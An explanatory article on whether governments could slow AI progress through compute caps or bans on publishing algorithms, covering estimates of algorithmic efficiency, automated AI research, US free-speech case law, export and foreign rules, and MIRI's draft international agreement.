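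He then counted how many of the innovations would have exceeded various caps. A hardware cap of eight H100s would have blocked only about half of them, as would a cap equal to the computing used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also inferred that American export controls on chips won't do much to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

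But the innovations that would have survived a cap are mostly older. Among innovations with non-negligible FLOP, the operations used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) and hardware capacity by 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). The computing a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. All eight 2024 innovations in the catalogue used more computing than GPT-2's training, so the GPT-2 cap would have blocked them in the form researchers carried them out.

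If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s. Excluding innovations that need negligible computation, the median will be about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. Those caps would still be 10 to 100 times below what companies used to train frontier models in 2025.

The published experiments leave out much of the computing that research uses. Barnett couldn't count failed experiments or the earlier work behind each innovation, and he often missed later tests that confirmed an idea at full scale. Hardware figures are missing for 13 of the 36 innovations, including most of the largest recent ones. He also had no access to the methods of closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and those methods may need more computing to develop.

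However, researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that take little computing to test. Barnett also left out post-training, the later phase that includes the reinforcement learning behind o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Post-training has usually taken much less computing than pre-training, although companies are spending more on it.

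Barnett works at MIRI, which advocates an international halt, and his result supports its view that governments would have to restrict research as well as chips. But his table lists the estimate for each innovation, so others can check the estimates against the original papers.

A cap strict enough to slow research would also be hard to enforce. Scher points out that eight H100 GPUs are more than an ordinary consumer owns but few enough to be effectively undetectable.

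### How a fixed threshold wears away

A government could forbid large training runs and still allow small experiments. But better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability, so a limit that prevents dangerous models today may not do so in a few years.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given performance falls about threefold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinionated newsletter article, collects several newer estimates, most of which are higher. A 2025 paper by Ho and others gives sixfold by its main method, and Scher guessed twentyfold that year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. The article's own best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval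 from 2 to 50.

If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of *F* is

$$t=\frac{\ln F}{\ln g}$$

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today and the law forbids any run above 10<sup>25</sup>. Once methods are ten times more efficient, a developer can train the model legally. Once they are a thousand times more efficient, training takes 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which a single server with eight H100s can perform in a year.

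| Requirement falls each year by a factor of | Source of the figure | Time for a tenfold saving | Time for a thousandfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | low end of the *International AI Safety Report* | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | Ho and others, 2025 | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 | best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | 1 year | 3 years |
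| 20 | Scher's guess, 2025 | 9 months | 2.3 years |

A government could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would bring more computers under supervision. Barnett argues that control through hardware would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. He thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research too.

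These rates are very uncertain. Researchers infer them from models that companies have already released, and often have to guess how much computing a company used. One method is to compare models of similar ability and measure how quickly the computing used to make them fell, but with few models this can give absurd answers. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the computing. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a factor of 244 million in a year.

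Other methods wrongly assume that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time. According to Epoch AI's article, correcting for this could make one of the estimated rates up to nine times slower.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The fast estimates are also puzzling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, even though both are transformers whose designs have a lot in common.

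Better training data may explain part of the gain. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares old and new model designs, and old and new collections of text. GPT-2 learned mainly from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer collections draw on the whole internet, and a trained program picks out the most useful text. On a simple reading of the result, which the article itself calls naive, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from such work on data. If that is even partly right, a ban on new learning algorithms would not affect an important source of progress.

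Another explanation is that some algorithms save more computing the more of it a developer uses. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this with small models. They compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, one of the older word-by-word networks. For both, they assumed that some error would remain however long the training, and measured how quickly the rest fell as they used more computing, *C*. Suppose that this part of the error is *aC*<sup>–α</sup> for the LSTM and *bC*<sup>–β</sup> for the transformer. A transformer can then match an LSTM trained with *C* operations while using fewer operations, by a factor of

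$$f(C)=\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta}C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

Gundlach and colleagues found that β was larger than α, so the saving grows with *C*. If the two were equal, the saving would be the same at every scale. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extended the curves to the amount of computing that notable models used in 2023, they estimated a saving of 352 times.

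Most other improvements tested in small models each reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a total reduction by a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes reduced computing by a factor of only 7.9.

The Chinchilla scaling laws were the other important change whose benefit depended on scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to put most of their extra computing into larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that developers should increase model size and the amount of data in equal proportion. By 2023, this correction had improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gained by then, measured on a logarithmic scale.

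The two discoveries needed very different amounts of computing. The transformer's inventors saw it beat the older designs in experiments that one H100 could now repeat in about 28 hours. Kaplan's team made its mistake partly because its models were too small, and the experiments that corrected it would take eight H100s a year. A strict compute cap would therefore probably have allowed the transformer but delayed the Chinchilla correction. Researchers under the cap might also not have found out how much the transformer would improve the largest models.

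The chance of missing a good idea could be greater for other algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that halves the computation needed for a run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations but cuts it a thousandfold for a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. Someone who could test it only on the smaller run would have little reason to prefer it to other modest improvements. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some valuable methods might even make small models worse.

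If they are right, limiting computing would slow algorithmic progress as well as the training of large models. Someone with a small computer would also gain much less from the published methods than the usual rates imply, which matters for the threshold. For a run of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023, which is less than hardware improves in a decade at the pace of Moore's law.

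A yearly rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a newer kind of transformer that needs half as much computing to train at any scale. It would seem to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, simply because companies keep training larger models, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

But the largest experiments Gundlach and colleagues ran were several powers of ten smaller than the 2023 models they drew conclusions about. They also did not study post-training or run their own tests of better data.

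*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that greater computing power explained most progress at the frontier, but that the computing needed for more modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Limiting computers therefore seems less likely to slow small developers. One possible reason for the fall is that the study counts anything that makes a finished model better for its size, including good data and the answers of stronger models. Training on those answers is called distillation. In an early example described in Epoch AI's article, the student model kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 per cent of the computing. Somebody still had to train the teacher, so a cap on large training runs would stop new teachers from appearing, though the existing ones would remain.

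### Can careful thought replace experiments?

If computing were capped, researchers might compensate by choosing their experiments more carefully. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which here is the percentage by which a company increases its computing per employee when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing. A company can largely replace either input with the other if the elasticity is well above 1, but needs them in fixed proportions if it is near 0.

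*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Its basic model gave 2.58, because computing had become much cheaper relative to staff and the companies had bought much more of it per employee.

They then counted experiments close in size to the largest models instead of raw computing. Because the largest models had grown so fast, these experiments had become more expensive relative to staff, yet the companies had spent a larger share of their budgets on them. This model gave an elasticity of about 0, which means extra researchers are of little use without more large experiments.

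These numbers have very different implications for a cap. In a standard economic formula, research effort *Y* depends on computing *K* and labour *L*:

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12K^{\rho}+\tfrac12L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=1-\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

Here σ is the elasticity, and the equal weights of one half on computing and labour are an assumption. Suppose a cap removes 99 per cent of a company's research computing but none of its staff. Research effort falls to about 35 per cent of its old level if σ is 2.58, about 4 per cent if σ is 0.7 (an estimate from American manufacturing), and about 1 per cent if σ is close to 0.

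The data cannot show which is closest. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training. That ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

The model based on large experiments also implies that if a law made the largest models smaller too, researchers could run as many experiments near the new maximum size as they could near the old one. They might then improve small models as fast as they used to improve large ones.

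Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to expect that a shortage of chips would matter less than the manufacturing estimate implies. With better algorithms, experiments need less computation, so researchers can run more of them on the same chips. Researchers can also learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments near that size has fallen, but algorithmic progress has not slowed.

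That last argument is the most persuasive because it rests on what has happened. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, progress may have kept up only because training runs kept growing and so benefited more from the transformer, and a cap would end that growth.

### When AI systems do the research

So far, limits on chips have not restricted researchers' thinking, but if AI systems take over research, the thinking will need chips too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the computing that runs automated researchers separately from the computing their experiments use. A laboratory under a hardware cap would have to divide its chips between the two.

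AI companies report that their systems already do a good deal of this work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code it adopted in May. In September it said that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. All of these claims are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 per cent.

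Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Better AI systems would find better algorithms, which would produce still better AI systems. But good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so each improvement in AI has to raise research productivity enough to make up for this.

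Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress would start a self-sustaining acceleration only if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. They call this calculation rough and say the gain has been increasing, so they don't rule out such an acceleration in the near future. They say a shortage of computing for experiments, among other things, could prevent it.

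Automated research would make hardware limits more important and harder to enforce. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which would fit in the memory of two servers with eight H100s each. If such a model could do good research, a group with two hidden servers would no longer need to recruit scarce experts. It would still need chips for experiments, and it couldn't use the ones running the AI researcher.

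Scher notes that governments would find AI systems that do research harder to detect than human researchers, because anyone can copy a model. But closely monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

Barnett concludes that governments would have to prevent anyone from training such a model, because no country could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A limit on chips would work much better before such models exist, when a secret project still has to find skilled people willing to join it.

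## Does the law allow a ban on publishing algorithms?

Governments have wide powers over who may buy and run chips, but a ban on publishing an algorithm restricts speech. The legal obstacle is greatest in the United States, where the First Amendment to the Constitution forbids Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", and judges can strike down laws that violate it.

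### The Pentagon Papers

American judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, government orders or rules that forbid speech in advance. If the government prosecutes an author after publication, the public can at least read the work and a jury can decide whether it broke the law. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court suggested that officials could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, but it left room for few other exceptions.

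In June 1971 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* began to print parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. The government asked the courts to stop them, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The Court's three-paragraph joint opinion held that the government had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying a prior restraint. It did not define that burden, and all nine justices wrote separate opinions.

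Lawyers usually quote the test in Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which only Byron White joined. Stewart voted against the government because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the government could never stop the press from publishing news. William Brennan would have allowed it in extreme cases, such as information that would "set in motion a nuclear holocaust".

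White also limited his vote to cases in which Congress had not authorised the restraint. Stewart wrote that if Congress passed a specific law on the subject, the courts would have to decide whether it was constitutional. A statute against publishing dangerous algorithms would supply the authority that was missing in 1971, so the government's defeat in the Pentagon Papers case doesn't settle whether the courts would uphold such a statute.

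### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1978 the editors of *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, asked a freelance writer named Howard Morland to investigate the secrecy around nuclear weapons. Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had no security clearance. Over six months he visited weapons plants, interviewed employees and worked out the main features of a hydrogen bomb. He and his editors hoped that an article explaining the design would show how little the secrecy achieved.

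A graduate student checking a draft showed it to George Rathjens, a professor at MIT. Rathjens had for years challenged his students to design a hydrogen bomb, and none had succeeded. He urged the magazine not to publish, and when the editors refused, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy. The editors also sent the department a copy and asked it to check the facts. Officials offered to help rewrite the secret passages, but the magazine declined. On 8 March 1979 the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, arguing that Morland's design was born secret.

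Judge Robert Warren was sceptical of censorship but granted the injunction on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he found that the article contained ideas vital to the bomb that were not public. He conceded that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb also needs a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and so get the bomb sooner. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an essential feature of the chain reaction out of an equation, an error that nobody noticed for about a year.

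Warren then reasoned that wrongly banning the article would damage freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war, which no court could undo. He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, a specific statute of a kind the justices in 1971 did not have.

Warren concluded that the article met Stewart's test, although he noted that only two justices had endorsed it. To do so, he had to read "immediate" loosely. Even a country that learned something from Morland's article would have needed years to build a bomb, and the government had claimed only that publication would increase the risk that other countries would get one, or get one sooner.

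The injunction applied to the magazine but not to others interested in the subject. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to complain that the government's own court papers had confirmed that Morland's design was broadly right. In June the student newspaper at Berkeley printed their letter in defiance of a court order. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected facts about nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote a long letter about what he had deduced from public sources and sent copies to several newspapers. The government obtained an order against the student paper, but on 16 September the *Madison Press Connection* printed his letter.

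The government then gave up both cases. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ended the appeal on 1 October with a bare dismissal, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, and the Justice Department later announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

The injunction had delayed the article for about six months, and no higher court ever decided whether the injunction was lawful. A lawsuit over an algorithm could go wrong in the same way, because the government would have to explain to a judge why the method was dangerous and might thereby show rivals which of thousands of published ideas were worth studying.

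### When code is speech

A paper that describes an algorithm in English and mathematics is plainly speech. Code is a harder case, because a programmer can read it to learn an idea but a computer can also run it. In three cases between 1999 and 2001, federal appeals courts considered whether code is speech.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish it as a paper and as source code, the form in which people write and read programs. The State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence, and he sued. In May 1999 two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, ruled in his favour. They held that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion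 and no court could review their decisions. That September the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In his case, the Sixth Circuit held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges said that courts weighing the government's reasons for restricting a program should also consider what the program can do.

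Eric Corley published a hackers' magazine whose website offered a program that decrypted DVDs. Film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law. In 2001 the Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but still upheld an order to take it down, because the law regulated what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed.

| Case | What the court decided | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
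| Progressive, 1979 | The government may block an article on bomb design | Nobody except the parties |
| Bernstein, 1999 | Licensing the publication of source code is an unlawful prior restraint | Nobody, because the court withdrew the opinion |
| Junger, 2000 | Source code is speech | Federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |
| Corley, 2001 | Code is speech, but the law may restrict its function | Federal courts in Connecticut, New York and Vermont |

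None of these rulings binds the federal courts in California, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

### Algorithms, weights and licences

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, used these cases to predict how American courts would treat restrictions on AI. Alex Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at MIRI. They support the two policies they examine, secrecy for dangerous research and a licence for releasing powerful models, and wanted to find versions that would survive in court.

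Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect algorithms but not weights. People write learning algorithms, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. Nobody discusses a model's trillions of weights one by one, and the weights determine what a machine computes without communicating an idea to a person. They therefore compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs.

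This comparison is weaker than Mark and Scher suggest. They write that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in Bernstein's case, but the judges expressly left that question open, and the court later withdrew the opinion. In Corley's case, the Second Circuit remarked that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would still be speech. Developers also publish weights so that other researchers can study them. But the ruling against Corley suggests that the government could restrict what weights do even if they are speech, so Mark and Scher are probably right that weights are easier to regulate than papers.

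They also suggest that research in a company might get less protection than research in a university. American courts do give less protection to commercial speech, but that mainly means advertising. The transformer paper, for example, came mostly from Google employees but wasn't an advertisement.

If AI research were classified, researchers would need the government's permission to publish it. Mark and Scher call this a classic prior restraint and apply Stewart's test to it. The government could show a court what a nuclear weapon does, but when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even the risk of human extinction.

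Mark and Scher attribute Stewart's test to the whole Court, which makes the law look more settled than it is. If a statute authorized the ban, the government might face an easier test, and Warren's ruling shows that a judge who fears a catastrophe may call a distant danger immediate. But the government would have trouble producing evidence in time, because rivals would probably have a method before anyone could show that it was dangerous. To block the transformer paper, for instance, government lawyers would have had to prove that a new translation method would surely cause irreparable damage.

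Mark and Scher think a licensing requirement for releasing models would be easier to defend in court. A company would have to show that a model was safe before selling access to it or publishing the weights, much as a manufacturer must before selling a new aircraft. They count this as an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow if the law sets clear standards, requires quick decisions, provides a right to go to court, and puts the burden of justifying a refusal on the government.

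These safeguards come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a board that licensed films. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), Justice Brennan dismissed the film cases as irrelevant to the Pentagon Papers because they concerned alleged obscenity. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, but everyone agreed that it protected the Pentagon Papers. If model releases turn out to be protected speech, a court could follow Brennan and hold that good procedures are not enough to justify a ban.

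Much then depends on whether the licence is content-neutral, meaning that it regulates speech without regard to its subject or message. A limit on loudspeakers at night is content-neutral, while a ban on speeches about war is content-based. A content-neutral rule need only substantially serve an important government aim, but a content-based rule must meet strict scrutiny, which requires it to serve a compelling aim and restrict little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher admit that safety tests could count as content-based, since an examiner who asks a model for instructions to make a biological weapon has to judge what the model writes.

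Mark and Scher think a licence might survive even then, because of *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let the government ban an American group from teaching international law and peaceful negotiation to two organisations on its list of terrorists, without having to prove that an attack was imminent. But the Court stressed that the law covered only help given in coordination with a listed group, and that Americans remained free to speak independently. Someone who publicly posts model weights or a paper is not coordinating with anyone, so the case supports a licence less than Mark and Scher suggest.

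Congress could also punish authors after publication. White pointed out in 1971 that the newspapers might still face criminal charges even though the government could not stop them from printing. A ban enforced this way would not be a prior restraint, but it would still single out speech by its content. Since 1999, a related federal law has made it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student intends to use it for one. A researcher who publishes a better learning algorithm at a conference has no such intention.

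No existing agency could impose either policy that Mark and Scher examined. In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to demand reports from AI companies, is meant to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict what companies release.

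Even with a new law, an agency would be slow to issue rules. The White House may take 90 days to review a proposed rule and another 90 to review the final version, with 30 to 180 days for public comment in between. If both reviews took the full 90 days, the process would last seven months to a year, not counting the time to write the rule. Mark and Scher want Congress to use its power to exempt AI rules from these procedures.

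### Export rules leave published research alone

The United States already restricts the transfer of technical knowledge to foreigners. The Commerce Department's export regulations cover some software and know-how as well as goods, but they exclude anything published. They also exclude fundamental research, which means work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. This second exclusion does not apply if the researchers have accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons.

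As a result, an employee of an American company can post a new learning algorithm on a public website without a licence, even though Chinese military engineers can read it. If the company keeps the algorithm secret and she emails it to a colleague in Shanghai, the regulations apply, but she would seldom need a licence, because the department's list of specially controlled technologies includes few AI algorithms.

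The regulations also cover "deemed exports". If an engineer in California explains a controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in the same office, the law treats the conversation as an export to China. Conversations with permanent residents of the United States or about published work are exempt.

The policy behind the exclusion for research dates from the dispute over cryptography and other sensitive science in the early 1980s. In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which covers federally funded research at universities and laboratories. Under the directive, fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government should classify the work. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive, but it is not a law, and any president could revoke it.

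The Commerce Department could also narrow its own exclusion for published information. That exclusion already leaves out some encryption software and computer files that let a machine produce a gun. Leaving out learning algorithms would face the same First Amendment objections as any other ban.

Scientific societies sometimes go further than the regulations require. In May 2019, after the department restricted trade with the Chinese company Huawei, the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after officials explained that the rules allowed peer review.

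Officials have also tried to control weights. In the last week of the Biden administration, in January 2025, it issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule made exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries, and it did not apply to published weights or to algorithms. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it.

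### Secret patents and a disputed threat

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government restrict even privately funded research. If a defence agency decides that publishing a patent application would endanger national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, as it did with George Davida's encryption device. About 6,000 such orders are in force, most of them on government-funded work. But the Act applies only to people who apply for a patent, so a machine-learning researcher can avoid it by publishing without applying for one.

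In January 2025, days after the release of DeepSeek-R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned trade in AI technology between the United States and China and forbidden Americans to do AI research in China or with Chinese institutions. Commentators pointed out that it might make downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime. The bill went to a committee and has not come to a vote in the Senate.

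Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI and opposes most regulation of it, says Biden administration officials told him in 2024 that the government could classify the mathematics behind AI. He made the claim in a podcast interview with the journalist Bari Weiss that December. He said the officials expected two or three large companies to control AI. When he objected that the mathematics was already public, by his account, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War.

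This account comes from Andreessen, who was supporting Donald Trump by the time he gave it. He did not name the officials, nobody in the administration has publicly confirmed the conversation, and no published document shows such a plan. Even if his account is accurate, the officials would have needed a new law to classify private AI research, because the Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information.

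### Europe, China and the right to science

European law protects research more explicitly than the American Constitution does, but it allows more exceptions. Article 13 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", but Article 52 permits restrictions that are set out in law, serve a legitimate public aim and are proportionate to that aim. A European court would therefore weigh the danger of an algorithm against the loss to science, starting from a less strict standard than Stewart's test.

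So far the EU has chosen not to regulate research. Its AI Act of 2024 exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university can develop and publish a new learning algorithm without any duties under the Act, but a company that sells a model trained with it has to comply.

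The EU's export rules also exempt basic research, but a Dutch court read that exemption narrowly in the case of Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper. Fouchier had obtained an export licence under protest, and his employer went to court to establish that he had never needed one. In 2013 the court sided with the government, partly because the work had a practical aim. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so it remains unsettled whether the exemption covers such work.

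International law recognises a right to science. Countries that have ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) promise to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research", though they may limit it by law to promote the general welfare. In 2020 the United Nations committee that interprets the covenant accepted that governments may take precautions against research that could cause unacceptable harm, even before the science is certain. China has ratified the covenant but the United States has only signed it, and no international court can force either to comply. A treaty banning AI research would not remove the obstacle posed by the US Constitution, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty cannot override it.

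China's constitution also promises freedom of scientific research, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law that violates it. The government restricts exports of some technologies. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of controlled exports, so ByteDance would have needed permission to sell the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos.

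China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, and exempt laboratories and companies that develop the technology without offering it publicly. But separate rules, in force since December 2023, require an ethics committee to review research that poses risks to society as well as to human subjects. Outside experts must then re-examine certain projects, including algorithms that could mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting people's safety. American review boards are told to ignore such risks to society. The Chinese rules show that a government can require approval before AI research begins, though China already censors its press and so has less reason to worry about free speech.

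### Why medical rules meet fewer objections

Rules on human experiments have survived in the United States partly because they mostly restrict conduct, such as injecting someone with a drug, which freedom of speech does not protect. They are also conditions of federal funding, which researchers are free to refuse.

Some legal scholars think the rules violate the First Amendment anyway. Philip Hamburger, a law professor, argued in *The New Censorship* (2004) that review boards amount to a licensing system for speech, like the one English governments used to control printers in the seventeenth century. Under the rules of the time, a sociologist who only wanted to interview people about their work might have needed a committee's permission, and the committee could tell her to change her questions. Hamburger also denied that the rules were merely a condition of funding, since the government had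 encouraged universities to apply them to research it did not pay for.

His argument is strong for interviews but weak for drug trials, where the danger comes from the drug. Courts have not adopted it, but regulators have accepted part of it. The revised Common Rule of 2018 no longer covers journalism, oral history or biography, and exempts most surveys and interviews from full review.

Training a model falls between an interview and a drug trial. It harms no one present, but it uses machines and electricity, which governments regulate for other reasons. When American cities considered bans on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, the law professor John Robertson argued that the First Amendment protects a scientist's choice of topic, though the government may regulate dangerous methods. On that view, Congress could limit the size of every training run but could not forbid small experiments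 merely because it feared what researchers would learn from them.

Even limits on computers may face legal obstacles. In April 2025 Montana passed a "right to compute" law, which requires the state to show a compelling reason for restricting private use of computing resources. The law binds Montana's government but could not block a federal limit.

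## How would a ban on AI research be defined and enforced?

The most detailed plans for a ban come from MIRI, whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it with today's methods. American courts might strike down its proposed limits on publishing. Even where the law allowed such limits, officials would have to decide which research to forbid and then find out whether anyone was doing it.

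### Why advocates want a ban

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares argue on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the transformer made it practical to train useful AI on specialised commercial chips, and that later discoveries might do the same for ordinary consumer hardware. Governments would then need much more intrusive controls, which would also fail sooner. They don't know how many breakthroughs separate today's AI from systems that can build smarter successors, but say it could be one or five.

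They accept that scientists would keep thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through an underground network. But they expect a law against publishing new AI algorithms to deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all companies. Police and intelligence agencies could pursue the rest, who would also lose most of their academic funding.

This is a reasonable answer to the claim that a ban must stop everybody to be worth having. Machine-learning research depends on salaries, computers and colleagues, and a ban could take away much of all three. But the figure of 99.9 per cent is a guess. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so stopping 99.9 per cent of them would still leave 70. Only eight people wrote the transformer paper, although they had Google's money and computers.

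Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned the argument into a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for an exception. First, algorithms keep improving, which would force governments to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Second, progress sometimes jumps, and a future jump might come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Third, someone might find an approach to AI that needs far less computing than today's neural networks.

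There is good evidence for steady progress and for occasional jumps, though researchers dispute their size. The danger from a wholly different approach is speculative, but it is the hardest to guard against because inspectors wouldn't know what to look for.

### What the draft would restrict

The United States and China would lead the agreement and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal, and those above 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The experiments in the transformer paper used less than 1 per cent of the computing at which monitoring begins, so these limits would not have touched them. To stop a discovery like that, the agreement relies on its Article VIII, which restricts four kinds of research:

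1. better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or dramatically reduce the computing needed;
2. methods for training such systems outside monitored facilities, or for getting around the limits on computation;
3. advances in manufacturing AI chips;
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The last three serve largely to protect the monitoring, which works only while dangerous AI requires many chips from a few factories.

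A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would classify all restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Prohibited research would have to stop, and governments would have to prevent people from helping with it. The draft's list of forbidden help includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. Scher and colleagues made the list long so that a project spread over several countries would break the rules in each one.

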